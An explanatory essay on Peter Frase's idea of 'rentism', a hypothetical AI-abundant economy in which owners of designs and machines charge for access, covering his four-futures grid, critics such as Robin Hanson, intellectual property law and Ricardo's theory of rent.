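# Rentism: abundance and hierarchy in an economy run by advanced AI

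## What does rentism mean, and where does the idea come from?

Rentism is a hypothetical form of society in which machines can supply nearly everything people want, yet a small class keeps its wealth and power by charging everyone else for access. The name comes from Peter Frase, a sociologist and an editor of the American socialist magazine *Jacobin*, who developed the idea between 2010 and 2016 as a thought experiment about automation and property, and meant it as a warning. Economists and writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now debate much the same possibility, though they seldom use his word.

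### Rent, wages and profit

A bakery on a busy corner supports three people. The assistant earns wages for her time. The baker bought the ovens and organises the work, and his profit is what remains after he has paid everyone else. The landlord owns the corner and charges 3,000 dollars a month, of which 1,000 would be enough to maintain the building and repay the cost of putting it up. He gets the other 2,000 because customers walk past that corner and nobody can make another one. In everyday speech all 3,000 dollars are rent, but economists use the word only for the 2,000. Rent in this sense is income from controlling something scarce or legally restricted, beyond what it takes to bring the thing into use. A rentier is a person or body that lives mainly on income from ownership.

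The rent in rentism need not come from land. When Frase explained his idea to Mark Karlin in *Futures Shaped by Automation and Catastrophe*, he compared the holder of a drug patent to a landlord. Both can charge whatever the market will bear, the patent holder because the law lets no one else make the drug. Nature limits the number of busy street corners, but without the patent, rival firms could make the drug, often for very little. Rentism depends on artificial scarcity, the usual term for a shortage that laws or technical locks create in goods that anyone could otherwise copy at almost no cost.

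Profit and rent are harder to separate than the bakery example suggests. In *Slouching towards rentier capitalism*, Frase (2011) borrows a test from the political theorist Michael Hardt. A capitalist who earns profit takes part in production by organising and disciplining people, while someone who collects rent stays more or less outside production and takes a share of the value others have produced. A baker who owns his corner site does both, and would struggle to say how much of his income is profit and how much is rent.

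Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do. Superintelligence is AI far better than people at almost all cognitive tasks. Labour-replacing AI means AI and robots that do almost all paid work better or more cheaply than people. Rentism presupposes only labour-replacing AI. AI can replace workers without being more intelligent than they are, and a superintelligence without robots could not do physical work such as plumbing.

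### The four futures

Frase assumes that production no longer requires human labour. He explains in *Four Futures*, his December 2011 *Jacobin* essay, that he did this to set aside an old socialist debate about how to manage work without bosses. He then asks whether there is enough cheap energy and raw material to give everyone a high standard of living, and whether people share that wealth as equals or an elite controls access to it. The two possible answers to each question give four societies.

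| | Abundance | Scarcity |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | Communism | Socialism |
| Hierarchy | Rentism | Exterminism |

Frase models communism on the television series *Star Trek*, and it has little to do with the Soviet Union. In the series, a device called the replicator makes any object on request and nobody has to work. People still compete for esteem, but they cannot convert one kind into another, so a celebrated musician gains no political influence from her music. Socialism has the same machines, but energy or materials are scarce, so someone must plan consumption rather than production. Frase imagines that everyone receives a wage as a human right, which is permission to use up a certain quantity of resources rather than payment for work.

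Exterminism, a word Frase took from the historian E. P. Thompson, is the worst of his four futures. Resources are scarce, and an elite has robots to do its work. The rest of the population is no longer useful to the elite and has become a danger to it. The rich withdraw behind walls, and Frase thinks their incentives could lead to mass killing.

Rentism has the same technology as communism, with equally good replicators and equally cheap energy. The two differ in who may use the technology and on what terms. Under rentism, the owners of designs collect a licence fee each time someone makes a copy. Comparing the two is rather like running a controlled experiment in which the technology is fixed and the class structure varies. Frase told Karlin that he drew up the pair to show that he disagreed with futurists who think technical change alone leads to a world of leisure.

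In *Four Futures*, Frase argues that an elite that can already have anything would still charge others for it because money also brings status and power over other people. He observes that nobody can spend a billion dollars on himself, yet some hedge fund managers make that much in a year and keep working to make more.

Rentism differs from exterminism partly in whether goods are scarce. On Frase's account, charging for access works only if goods can be produced in arbitrarily large amounts. If giving most people a decent life would make the owners' lives worse, the owners have a motive to abandon everyone else. Under rentism, the owners still want other people as customers, so ordinary people keep some value to the rich. This reliance on customers is also the system's main weakness, because people without wages can't buy what they want.

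### From a blog post to a book

Frase described the scenario in *Anti-Star Trek* in December 2010, a year before he called it rentism. He kept the replicator and the free energy of the television series and asked how a system of money, profit and class power could survive them. His answer was patents and copyrights. At the time, he used the terms "rentier form of capitalism" and "rentier-capitalists".

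The post found a wide audience only in July 2011, when the commentator Matt Yglesias cited it with approval and the economist Robin Hanson attacked it. By then Robert Kuttner, Paul Krugman and Mike Konczal, none of them a Marxist, had also begun to write about the power of rentiers in American politics after the financial crisis. Konczal, looking for a general theory of the conflict between rents and profits, had turned to an essay of Hardt's, and Frase took up its historical scheme. In this scheme, the dominant property under feudalism and early capitalism is land, which cannot move, and owners live on rent. Under industrial capitalism, movable goods become the dominant property and profit replaces rent. Immaterial property such as patents, copyrights and financial claims is now becoming dominant, and rent is returning.

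That August, in *The Return of the Politics of Debt*, Frase added debt as a second support for the system, one he thought he had tended to overlook. People might become technically able to live without a wage but still have to work for a boss to pay off their debts. Debt plays only a small part in the later versions, as one of several unsatisfactory ways to keep consumers spending.

The *Jacobin* essay came out four months later, during Occupy Wall Street. Its pages on rentism reuse much of the 2010 post, in places almost word for word. Frase added the grid, the name, and the claim that such a society would no longer be capitalist. He soon applied the name to the present too. In 2013 the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the national accounts, decided to count spending on research and on artistic originals as investment in lasting assets. In *We Have Always Been Rentiers*, Frase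 interpreted this as a step in the development of rentism, a statistical change to match the earlier changes in the law.

Frase's book *Four Futures* followed in 2016, with a chapter on each society. Its opening sentence now names two "specters", ecological catastrophe and automation. In a review for Oxfam, Duncan Green (2018) quotes Frase's description of the rentism chapter as "largely a reflection on intellectual property". Green also found in it a maxim of the economist Richard Freeman, that whoever owns the robots owns the world. The maxim covers physical machines as well as patents, and it comes closer to what worries people about AI.

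### A warning, and a simplified one

Frase calls rentism an "absurdist dystopia". He calls all four societies ideal types, the sociologist Max Weber's term for a deliberately simplified model that matches no real society but helps explain how real ones work. His precedent was the purely capitalist economy that Marx analysed in *Capital*. Frase concedes that abundance and equality are matters of degree, and he describes his futures as roads that humanity might start down without reaching the end of any. Some years later, in *We Can Be Certain That Capitalism Will End*, he told the Rosa Luxemburg Foundation that these futures exaggerated tendencies already present.

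Frase neither recommends rentism nor predicts it. He says he is certain only that capitalism will end, because no social system has yet lasted forever, and he is wary of predictions about what comes next. In *What can Star Wars and Star Trek really tell us about the future?*, Frase (2016) prefers fiction to futurism that sets dates, such as Ray Kurzweil's confident forecast of humanlike machine intelligence by 2049. Progress in AI therefore doesn't prove Frase right, since his argument takes advanced machines as given and concerns what their owners could do with them.

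Some critics think Frase assumed too much. Anthony Galluzzo (2017), in *boundary 2*, complains that Frase uses science fiction to avoid every hard question about whether full automation is feasible and where its energy and materials would come from; a 3D printer, unlike a replicator, needs raw material. Hanson (2011), in *Why Hate Anti-Star Trek?*, had already argued that matter and energy can never be in infinite supply and that even a communist *Star Trek* would need people to enforce limits on their use. Frase replied that he had deliberately left the allocation of scarce goods out of the story because it is an old and less interesting problem. That is a fair defence of a thought experiment, but it doesn't help anyone extend the conclusion to an actual economy, where the amount of remaining scarcity would determine which column of the grid applies.

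Other critics dispute the word dystopia. Hanson argued that in a world of replicators most lasting value comes from better designs, and he saw nothing horrifying in paying the people who contribute them. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale (2017), in *Commonweal*, likewise thought that Frase should have taken the case for intellectual property more seriously. He argued that copyright lets people without capital turn their own labour into an asset, and that a patent assures investors that they can recover their money even if the product is easy to copy. Both arguments are strong as long as people do the designing. They would be much weaker under labour-replacing AI, because machines would do most of the designing and the fees would go to whoever owned the machines. The argument about investors would hold for longer, since somebody must still pay for the research.

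### Capitalism, feudalism or something new?

Frase's claim that rentism is not capitalism rests on Marx's formula M–C–M′. An owner uses money (M) to buy commodities (C), including the working time of people who have little else to sell. These workers produce goods worth more than their wages and materials cost. The owner sells the goods for a larger sum (M′) and begins again. In Marx's theory, money becomes capital only when it is used to hire wage labour, so without workers, owners could keep accumulating money only by drawing rents from what they control. Such a society would still have rich people who call themselves capitalists, but it would lack capital in Marx's sense, which Frase considers the defining feature of capitalism.

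Whether rentism breaks with capitalism depends on how capitalism is defined. If capitalism means private ownership and production for sale, rentism is still capitalism, because it has owners, firms, prices and a great deal of advertising. Frase himself presented the same scenario in a 2010 blog post as a way to maintain capitalism. In his later essay, he put it in a different category, though the imagined society had hardly changed.

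The book's reviewer in *New Politics*, a socialist journal, was unsure whether rentism needed its own category. Political economists usually call it rentier capitalism, the reviewer notes, although renting out ideas differs enough from renting out land that a new term may be justifiable. The reviewer's more serious complaint is that rentism "is our present reality, not a future". The reviewer cites an estimate that rents already make up a third of US output, a figure that would be higher if it covered platforms such as Uber and Airbnb.

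"Rentier capitalism" is an older phrase than "rentism". The Austrian geographer Hans Bobek developed the concept in the 1950s to describe ancient and Middle Eastern economies in which landowners extracted income and invested little. Writers now use it for richer countries. In *Euphoria of the Rentier*, Moreno Zacares describes Brett Christophers's account, in which modern rentiers draw income from digital platforms and natural-resource reserves as well as from land and finance, and their safe monopolies discourage productive investment. Guy Standing, in *The Five Lies Of Rentier Capitalism*, points to patents that guarantee a monopoly for 20 years and copyrights that last 70 years after the author's death.

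These accounts describe economies with many workers, as do the *New Politics* reviewer's own examples, which include platform drivers and the clerks who process insurance claims in doctors' offices. A country in which a third of income is rent and most adults work for wages has a good deal of rentier capitalism but, by Frase's definition, no rentism, because its owners still need workers. The economy that Christophers describes is also sluggish, whereas rentism assumes machines that can make almost anything. The reviewer is right that the legal devices already exist, and Frase drew on them in describing rentism.

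Another group of writers prefers to speak of feudalism. The economist Michael Hudson (2012), in *The Road to Debt Deflation, Debt Peonage, and Neofeudalism*, argued that Western capitalism was ending in a "neo-rentier economy" which holds people down through debt. Pascal Stiefenhofer (2025), in *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI*, applies the image to AI: if machines produce value without human participation and the proceeds go to those who own the infrastructure, then ownership of AGI dictates economic power much as land once did. He proposes an index to track the change,

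S = (w_AGI · L_AGI + r_AGI · K_AGI) / Y,

where L_AGI is the labour that AGI performs and w_AGI its rate of pay, K_AGI is the capital in AGI's hands and r_AGI the return on it, and Y is total income. At 0 all income flows to human labour and human-owned capital; at 1 it all flows to AGI. The trouble is that S does not register who stands behind the AGI. It would approach 1 if ten families owned every machine, and it would approach 1 if every citizen held an equal share. The first case might be rentism and the second would be close to Frase's communism, so the index measures automation and leaves the feudal part of the claim to be argued separately.

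Frase had already rejected the feudal comparison. When Konczal saw the return of rent as a step backwards in history, Frase answered that the resemblance to feudalism was superficial, because the people at the bottom do such different things. Peasants worked scattered plots and had few dealings with one another, which Marx thought made them politically helpless. The people who create value for Google and Facebook do it by communicating and collaborating, so they might learn to act together. That argument suited the internet of 2011, but it applies poorly to rentism, because the owners hardly need what the majority produces. The feudal analogy fails for the same reason. A lord lived off his peasants' work and had to leave them enough to go on working, just as an employer has to keep his staff alive and more or less willing. The rentist elite needs other people only to buy things and, at most,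 to guard its property. If we classify societies by how rulers depend on the ruled, Frase was right to want a new word.

### What writers on AI call it

Few people who write about AI use the word "rentism", and the phrases they use instead can mislead because their meanings differ. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren (2024) uses "rentier class" to mean the whole of humanity, living well off an economy that AI systems run. He thinks this may be the closest thing to a good outcome from a purely human point of view, but doubts that it would happen by default. If people held their shares on roughly equal terms, this outcome would be closer to communism in Frase's grid than to rentism, which Frase treats as a dystopia.

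Frase's concern with a fixed hierarchy reappears in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a response to an essay that predicts "eternal stagnant wealth inequality". In that scenario, AI does all the work, including founding companies, and everyone's investments grow at the same rate, so nobody can overtake anyone richer. The term "permanent underclass" refers to the people at the bottom of this divide. Such a society need not restrict access to anything, so its poorest member could live in luxury while forever remaining a millionth as rich as the richest. Under rentism, by contrast, the poor go without goods that would cost almost nothing to provide.

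The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) emphasizes government in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*. He allows that AI may create a superabundant world of unprecedented freedom, but explores a "tail risk", an unlikely but grave outcome, in which AGI concentrates the global economy and breaks democratic institutions. These two possibilities match the left-hand column of Frase's grid fairly well, although Frase never estimated how likely the bad one was, and Carvalho does so roughly.

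Others compare AGI with oil. In political science, a rentier state is one that lives on income from a natural resource. It needs little tax from its citizens, so it has little reason to look after them. A government or company with enough income from AI might come to resemble one. This comparison captures the loss of bargaining power better than Frase's scenario does, because his owners still depend on the public for licence fees, while an oil exporter with foreign buyers does not. It also draws attention to physical property. Frase's rentiers own patterns, which anyone could copy if the law allowed it. Writers on AI worry about owners who also hold data centres, chips and power supplies, which would not become free if copyright law changed.

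## How would owners charge for goods that cost almost nothing to make?

When a good costs little to make but sells at a high price, other producers usually enter the market and undercut the seller. The price then falls towards the marginal cost, which is the cost of making one more unit. If that cost is close to zero, the price will be too. The legal scholars Lemley and Desai (2023) explain in *Scarcity, regulation, and the abundance society* that patents and copyrights prevent this by letting the owner of an idea decide how many copies exist and set their price. Frase's thought experiment extends this control to every object people use.

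### The licensed replicator

In Frase's scenario, households can get a replicator only under a company's licence, which forbids them to give the machine away or use it to make another. They also pay for each object they make. *Star Trek*'s Captain Jean-Luc Picard, who likes to order "tea, Earl Grey, hot", would owe a fee to the company that owns the copyright in the pattern for hot Earl Grey, and Frase supposes that another company would own the one for cold tea. Anyone who makes tea without paying becomes an outlaw, much like people who share music files online.

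The ban on copying replicators matters more than the fee for tea. If an unlicensed replicator and each of its copies made another every day, there would be more than a million after 20 days, and few people would need to pay for anything. Lemley and Desai point out that a 3D printer can already print another 3D printer. The owners would therefore want a lock inside each replicator that allowed only patterns with a paid licence, and they would have to catch almost everyone who removed the lock. One reader of Frase's post doubted that they could, given how often people already break the locks on their own devices.

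The owners would also need money that replicators could not copy. Another reader reminded Frase of "Pandora's Millions", a 1945 story by George O. Smith in which the characters invent a material that explodes when a replicator scans it. An electronic ledger would be a safer way to prevent counterfeiting.

Ordinary property rights would not be enough to support these fees. The libertarian economists Michele Boldrin and David Levine, whom Frase quotes, point out that someone who makes a cup of coffee may drink it or sell it, but can't tell the buyer how to drink it. Patents and copyrights do give their holders this kind of control, which Boldrin and Levine describe as "your right to control my copy of your idea". The owner of the pattern for Picard's tea can therefore charge him for replicating it, even if he owns the energy, the raw material and the cup, and even though nobody else has any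 less tea than before.

Suppose a pattern can be copied for free, and three households would pay up to 10, 6 and 2 dollars for it. If the owner must charge everyone the same fee, he earns the most at 6 dollars, where two households buy and he takes in 12. At 10 dollars he would take in 10, and at 2 dollars only 6. The household that would have paid 2 dollars goes without, even though supplying it would cost nothing. Economists call this a deadweight loss. Today's patents and copyrights cause it too, but under rentism it would affect nearly everything people consume.

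Some readers objected that copyright eventually expires and might not cover replicator patterns. In *Anti-Star Trek Revisited*, Frase (2011) agreed with Yglesias's reply that laws can change, especially when powerful rentiers want them to. He was already collecting signs of such a change. In July 2011, US prosecutors charged the activist Aaron Swartz over mass downloads from JSTOR, a database of academic articles. Swartz had lawful access through the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but the indictment also accused him of evading JSTOR's blocks and entering a wiring closet to connect a computer. The US attorney said that "stealing is stealing whether you use a computer command or a crowbar". Frase was struck by news reports that JSTOR "got the documents back", since it had never lost them.

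### Who would still have a job?

People need an income to pay the fees, and replicators have ended factory work. Frase expects four occupations to survive, at least for a time: creators, lawyers, marketers and guards.

Creators design new things to copy. There would be few creators, because once someone designs a chair, replicators can make a billion copies. Many people also create for pleasure, so Frase expects companies to look through the work of unpaid amateurs, pick out promising ideas and buy the rights.

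Companies whose wealth consists of patents and copyrights would constantly sue one another, which would make more work for lawyers, but Frase thought that firms would soon learn to file lawsuits in bulk with hardly any human lawyers. He thought this might still create some jobs, because people too poor to buy legal software might each have to keep a human lawyer on retainer to fight off the claims. But a story he passed on in 2011 suggests that the business needs few people. The American radio programme *Planet Money* had investigated companies that buy patents to demand fees and sue. One of them, Oasis Research, acquired a patent in June 2010 and within a month had sued more than a dozen technology firms. Its office was on a corridor of locked, unlit rooms in Marshall, Texas, and the companies there appeared to have no employees.

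Owners would need marketers because, when goods cost nothing to make, the main threat to an owner is a rival's more popular pattern. The number of patterns keeps growing, but customers' money and free time do not, so firms would compete fiercely for attention. Frase expected data mining and machine learning to reduce the number of people needed for this marketing.

Rentism would need a great deal of what the economists Samuel Bowles and Arjun Jayadev call "guard labour", the work of monitors, guards and soldiers who enforce property claims and produce nothing themselves. People would break the law at home by making things for themselves, so someone would have to watch what used to be private behaviour. In *Four Futures*, Frase borrows examples from the novelist Charles Stross, who imagined hitmen pursuing copyright infringers and back-alley operators running 3D printers while evading the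 police. Surveillance drones could replace many of the human guards.

In 2010 Frase thought creators might be an exception to automation, but a year later, in *Four Futures*, he allowed that computers might do some of the inventing too. By 2023 Lemley and Desai described AI systems that produced writing, pictures and films on request. Such output reduces the need to pay designers, whether or not the law treats it as anyone's property. Companies might also persuade people to work for nothing. Frase's example is a game by the computer scientist Luis von Ahn, in which players identified objects in photographs for fun and so helped build a database for image searches.

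Techdirt's *Star Trek In The Age Of Intellectual Property*, a 2011 response to Frase, was more hopeful. It predicted work for replicator repairers and argued that every new abundance creates new scarcities, which lead to new markets, mostly in services. History offers some support. Lemley and Desai report that agriculture employed 41 percent of American workers in 1900 and less than 2 percent in 2002, and most of the displaced workers found other work. But they moved into work that machines could not yet do, and labour-replacing AI would by definition leave very little such work. The best hope for human workers would be jobs for which customers insist on a person.

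### The shortage of customers

The surviving jobs are unlikely to pay enough people enough money. People may want tea and chairs as much as ever, but sellers earn nothing from people who can't pay. Economists call wants backed by money effective demand, and Frase regards the lack of it as rentism's fundamental problem. Industrial capitalism had a milder version of this problem, because each employer wanted to pay his own workers little but sell to other employers' well-paid workers.

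Suppose ten firms of equal size own all the patterns and together hope to sell licences worth 100 million dollars a year. Each firm pays 2 million dollars in wages, so households earn 20 million, which they spend on licences, divided equally among the firms. If the owners buy no licences themselves, sales fall 80 million dollars short. The firms could make up the difference if every firm gave households 8 million dollars, but households would spend only a tenth of each firm's gift on that firm's own licences. The firm would get back 0.8 million in sales and be 7.2 million worse off than if it had given nothing.

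| Firms that give 8 million | Household spending (millions) | Sales per firm (millions) | Left for each firm that gives (millions) | Left for each firm that doesn't (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 0 | n/a |
| 9 | 92 | 9.2 | −0.8 | 7.2 |
| 1 | 28 | 2.8 | −7.2 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 20 | 2 | n/a | 0 |

Each firm is better off keeping its money, whatever the others do. Frase calls this a collective action problem. Redistribution may benefit the owners as a class, but each would like the others to pay for it. The problem shrinks as ownership becomes more concentrated. With two firms, a donor would recover half its gift, and a single owner of every pattern would recover all of it.

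In the table, the owners as a class make no money whether all ten firms give or none does. If all ten give, the owners pay out 100 million dollars in wages and gifts and receive 100 million in fees. If none gives, they pay out 20 million and receive 20 million. What they gain in both cases is their employees' work and the power that comes from controlling other people's access to the machines. So if redistribution is good for the owners as a class, as Frase says, the benefit cannot be financial, at least in this example.

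A similar problem would arise earlier, while firms still have workers to replace. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) contains a formal model in which several identical firms each decide how much of their workforce to replace with AI. Suppose one of the ten firms above replaces a worker who earns 50,000 dollars, and the machine costs nothing. The firm saves 50,000 dollars and loses 5,000 in sales, while its rivals lose the other 45,000. In the model, firms therefore automate more than is good for them as a group, and in the extreme case they end up with "boundless productivity and zero demand". A tax on capital income doesn't help, because it lowers profits without making the next task less attractive to automate. A tax on each automated task helps if it equals the loss of demand that the firm would otherwise ignore. Under rentism it would be too late for such a tax, since machines would already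 do the work. A profits tax could still raise money to give to consumers, as Frase had in mind.

Frase considers several ways to keep people buying. The government could tax profitable firms and pay everyone a guaranteed income, or it could demand some pointless work in return for the money. Either policy would follow the social philosopher André Gorz's principle that people's purchasing power should depend on how much wealth society produces, not on how much they work. In the ten-firm example, taxing all the firms equally would leave none of them worse off than no tax. But real firms differ in size and popularity, and each would lobby to shift the tax onto the others. Printing money would only disguise the transfer from owners, because inflation would reduce the value of the money they already hold. Frase expects them to resist that too.

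Debt would only postpone the problem. If households borrowed the missing 80 million dollars at 5 percent interest, they would owe 84 million a year later, more than four times their annual wages, and would have to borrow again to buy the next year's licences. Lenders might still value the power that debt gives them over people, but they could not expect repayment.

Frase does not discuss lower prices. Because copies cost nothing, the ten firms could sell the same licences for a total of 20 million dollars, and households could buy them all. Film studios learned a similar lesson from videotape. Lemley and Desai recount that studios first charged 80 to 90 dollars for a film, a price that made sense only for rental shops, until a few tried 19.95. By 1996 Americans spent 7.2 billion dollars a year buying tapes and 9.2 billion renting them. If owners under rentism also cut their prices, the shortage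 of demand would lead to low fees, and most people could live quite well. But price cuts would not help someone with no income, and owners would not always choose to make them. In the example of the three households, the owner earned most by ignoring the poorest one.

### Why would the owners bother?

A rentier with a replicator could make whatever he wanted, so it is not obvious why he would need anyone's money. In *Four Futures*, Frase suggests two reasons. The first is that no one may own enough patterns to live on. Someone with the rights to an apple can eat apples for free, but he has to pay for everything else. The rentier class would then consist of people whose licences bring in at least enough to cover their own fees. Every fee is income for someone else, so if some people receive more than they pay, the rest must pay more than they receive and find the difference elsewhere.

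This explanation works best if ownership is widely scattered. If thousands of people each held a pattern or two, none of them could afford to stop charging. But if ten firms held all the patterns, their owners could let one another use them for free, as companies with large patent portfolios sometimes do, and would need nothing from the public. Frase imagines a small elite, so he needs another explanation for why it would charge everyone else.

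Frase also returns to the motive he began with, power over other people. Owners might hire large numbers of servants as a mark of status, as the rich did in nineteenth-century England, even though machines could do the work. This would solve more of the demand problem than Frase makes clear. An owner who gives 8 million dollars to the public mainly benefits his rivals, but one who spends it on servants gets 8 million dollars' worth of service, so he has no reason to wait for other owners to do the same. Licence fees would then keep people available for hire, since few would work as servants if they could make everything they needed at home. Such a society would have wage labour again, but it would still not be capitalist in Marx's sense, because the owners would hire servants without expecting to profit from their work.

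It is less clear that the rich would want this. Frase's hedge fund managers may only be competing with one another, and people can compare fortunes without making strangers pay for tea. But rentism might not depend on anyone wanting it. If it developed out of today's patents and copyrights, each owner would inherit rights with a market value, and anyone who gave those rights away would bear the whole loss while hardly changing the system. Owners could keep charging for the same reason they refuse to fund their rivals' customers.

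The owners could also supply the missing demand themselves. In the ten-firm example, households spend 20 million dollars on licences. If the owners bought the other 80 million dollars' worth from one another, each firm would sell 10 million, pay 2 million in wages and pass 8 million on to its owners. They could spend it again the next year, so no one would have to subsidise the public. The demand problem depends on owners saving most of their income. *The AI Layoff Trap* assumes the extreme case, since owners in its basic model spend nothing on the firms' products.

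Rentism would probably survive the lack of customers. Owners need only a limited amount of everyday goods such as tea, but they could pay one another enormous sums for exclusive designs, private space programmes or research into longer life. Frase's rentiers value the majority chiefly as customers, so if owners traded only with one another, they would have little reason to care whether the rest of the population could afford anything.

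### The exchange with Robin Hanson

Hanson had recently written that innovation might one day account for more than half of economic output, and a comment on that post led him to Frase's idea. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he defended the society that Frase had meant as a nightmare, and Frase replied within days.

Hanson argued that even an equal society must enforce limits on matter and energy, a problem Frase had set aside. If he is right, an equal society would also need guard labour, though rentism would need more because its guards would have to protect designs as well as materials. Hanson also pointed out that Starfleet, the space navy in *Star Trek*, is very hierarchical and has a large budget. He accused Frase of preferring inequality created by government to inequality created by voluntary trade. Frase answered that the navy's ranks exist because of hostile aliens and have nothing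 to do with how the economy works. That answers the charge, but it doesn't explain who would control the replicators in an equal society.

They disagreed more seriously about paying designers, which Hanson had defended. Frase replied that paying someone for a good idea is different from paying her every time anyone uses it. He also doubted that most ideas have a single creator, because inventors build on earlier work, depend on a peaceful and well-educated society, and often make the same discovery simultaneously. Frase agreed with Boldrin and Levine that the difficult part is putting an idea into practice.

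The distinction between paying once and paying for each use is a good one, but a government that buys a design outright has to guess its value before people have used it. Fees for each use make the guess unnecessary, because an unpopular design earns little, but they exclude people who can't afford them. Many countries accept that trade-off for medicines and films. It would be much harder to justify in a world of replicators, where the fee would often be the only reason anyone went without.

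Frase assumed that Hanson believed in a moral right to payment. After a reader told him that Hanson in fact judges intellectual property by its results, Frase added an apology to the top of his post. The two therefore disagree less than their tone suggests. Both could accept charging fees if this produces enough good designs to justify the cost, but they would have to find out whether it does.

Hanson's strongest argument was against Frase's claim that design would never employ many people. Hanson agreed that a single design might take little work, but pointed out that finding a good one means searching through a vast number of possibilities. People have to propose candidates, test them, find out what is wrong and try again. This, he wrote, "can use up practically unlimited labor". If he is right, design could provide work for everyone and there would be no shortage of customers. Each firm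 would have a reason to hire designers, since better patterns would attract customers from its rivals.

Frase's reply did not address this argument, but his premises suggest an answer. Even if the search is endless, machines could carry it out. Hanson's argument works against the original replicator story, in which people still do the designing. It weakens once machines take over that work, as does his case for paying designers, because firms will then spend their research budgets on computing power and laboratories instead of wages.

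### Could the law keep designs scarce?

Frase also concluded from the exchange that people are unlikely to accept permanent fees on everything as long as they see patents and copyrights as a means to an end. The US Constitution treats them this way, allowing Congress to grant them for limited times to promote science and the useful arts. Frase thought that rentism would require people to start seeing copying as theft and control over ideas as a basic right of their creators.

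Legal scholars may already be moving in that direction. In *Faith-Based Intellectual Property*, Lemley (2015) observes that the evidence does not fully justify current intellectual property rights, and that more and more of his colleagues have responded by defending those rights as moral ends in themselves. He finds their arguments unpersuasive. The trend fits Frase's prediction, but law professors' opinions are weak evidence of what the public would tolerate.

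Lemley also doubts that the law could preserve scarcity for long. *IP in a World Without Scarcity* (2015) starts from a premise much like Frase's. The internet separated information from the physical objects that used to carry it, and 3D printing, robotics and synthetic biology may do the same for many other goods. Most of the value would then lie in designs. One response would be to extend intellectual property to everything, as rentism does. Lemley points out that lawmakers first tried this on the internet, without stopping unauthorised copying. His summary for a Yale conference, *IP in World Without Scarcity* (2014), mentions 50,000 lawsuits, a series of harsher laws and a publicity campaign that began in elementary schools. Meanwhile people produced far more creative work than before, often without payment, which weakens the argument that fees are necessary.

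He compares patents and copyrights with the rules that once kept competitors out of the airline, trucking and telephone industries. Governments believed those industries could not survive without protection, and were often wrong. He also predicts that intellectual property will not stop abundance, just as farm price supports have not "kept us all farmers". But this comparison is less reassuring than he intends, because price supports did raise the income of those who still farmed. Intellectual property laws can likewise determine who profits from abundance, even if they fail to prevent it.

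Lemley was right that lawsuits could not stop people from copying music, but rights holders found that they could earn a great deal without stopping it. According to Lemley and Desai, recorded-music revenues fell for more than a decade after 1999 as file sharing spread, then grew for seven years after 2014 and reached $25.9 billion worldwide in 2021. Songs had not become any harder to copy, but streaming services had made it easier to pay a modest subscription than to look for free copies. Copyright still prevented rival companies from openly offering the same songs for free. A rentist economy might work in the same way, with owners charging a monthly fee for the replicator and largely ignoring the few people who evade it.

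Lemley also claims that people will create without the prospect of fees. Music is an easy case for this claim because many people enjoy making it. He and Desai acknowledge that some products of synthetic biology will have to pass expensive safety regulation, and that developers will need a way to recover the cost. They also expect established companies to resist abundance. *Intellectual Property Law and Post-Scarcity Society* (Beebe, 2019) describes a proposal by Desai and Gerard Magliocca to limit or abolish personal liability for 3D printing at home. Rights holders could then sue only people who sold copies, not people like Picard who made them for their own use. If lawmakers extended that exemption to replicators, the fee for each cup of tea would disappear.

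Beebe thinks the law will keep some things scarce because consumers want it to. He draws on John Maynard Keynes, who in 1930 distinguished needs people feel regardless of what others have from needs they satisfy only by rising above others. Abundance can meet only the first kind. Beebe cites a 1955 American case in which a company called Mastercrafters sold a $30 electric clock that looked like the Atmos, a prestigious clock that cost $175. No buyer mistook one for the other, but the judge still stopped the sales because visitors might take the cheap clock for the expensive one and give its owner undeserved prestige. Singapore's Court of Appeal, however, rejected a similar claim by Louis Vuitton over the flower pattern on a watch.

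In a later version of the lecture, *Intellectual Property Law and the Dream of Post-scarcity Society* (2025), Beebe adds that many people want to be different from others without being superior to them, and that they will also look for rare things to own. This is a plausible reason to expect some artificial scarcity in any rich society, even one without a ruling class. It does not explain why anyone would restrict ordinary food or medicine, which people want for their own sake and which are just as useful when everyone has them.

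## What would still be scarce enough to earn rent?

If a government under rentism repealed every patent and copyright, the artificial scarcity of tea, medicine and furniture would end at once. Land would remain scarce even if the government abolished private landownership, because the amount of land would not change. Not everyone could live by the sea, and people who were free to trade places would still pay to live there. Physical scarcity of this kind ends only when someone finds more of the resource, learns to use less of it or discovers a substitute.

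Many valuable things are scarce partly because they are hard to produce and partly because rules or owners restrict them. A data centre needs cables and transformers, but also permits, which officials could issue faster. Advanced chips come from factories that take years to build, and patents and trade secrets discourage rivals from building their own. An AI model, by contrast, is as easy to copy as the patterns in Frase's story, and it stays scarce only while its owner can keep it secret or take copiers to court.

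*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) lists energy, land, minerals, computing infrastructure and positional goods, which people value for the rank they confer, among the things that may stay scarce after AGI. *Abundance Has a Landlord* (Malik, 2026) argues that AI is already making knowledge less valuable and ownership of physical ground more valuable. Even if AI makes most goods cheap, the things that stay scarce will become expensive and bring their owners most of the income only under certain conditions. The economist David Ricardo had worked out some of these conditions by 1817.

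### Ricardo's farms

Ricardo, in *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, imagines three grades of land that yield 100, 90 and 80 quarters of corn (a quarter is an old measure of grain) with the same labour and equipment. As long as there is plenty of the best land, nobody pays to use it. When a growing population forces farmers to cultivate the second grade too, a farmer will give up to 10 quarters to work the best land instead, so its owner can charge 10. Once the third grade comes into use, the best land earns 20 quarters in rent, the second grade earns 10 and the third earns nothing.

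The rent on a piece of land therefore depends on how much better it is than the worst land people still need. The price of corn has to cover the cost of growing it on that worst land, which earns no rent. Ricardo concluded that high rents are a result of expensive corn, not a cause. If all landlords gave up their rents, he wrote, corn would cost the same and some farmers would merely "live like gentlemen". A patent fee does raise the price of a product, which becomes cheaper as soon as the owner stops charging.

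Ricardo also saw that progress can reduce rent. In another of his examples, four equal investments in farming yield 100, 90, 80 and 70 quarters, and landlords collect 30, 20 and 10 on the first three, or 60 in all. Then better methods add 25 quarters to each. If people still want only about 340 quarters, farmers can drop the least productive investment and grow 345 with the other three, and the landlords' total falls to 30. Ricardo thought the drop would be temporary, since the population would eventually grow as food got cheaper, and people would need the poorer land again.

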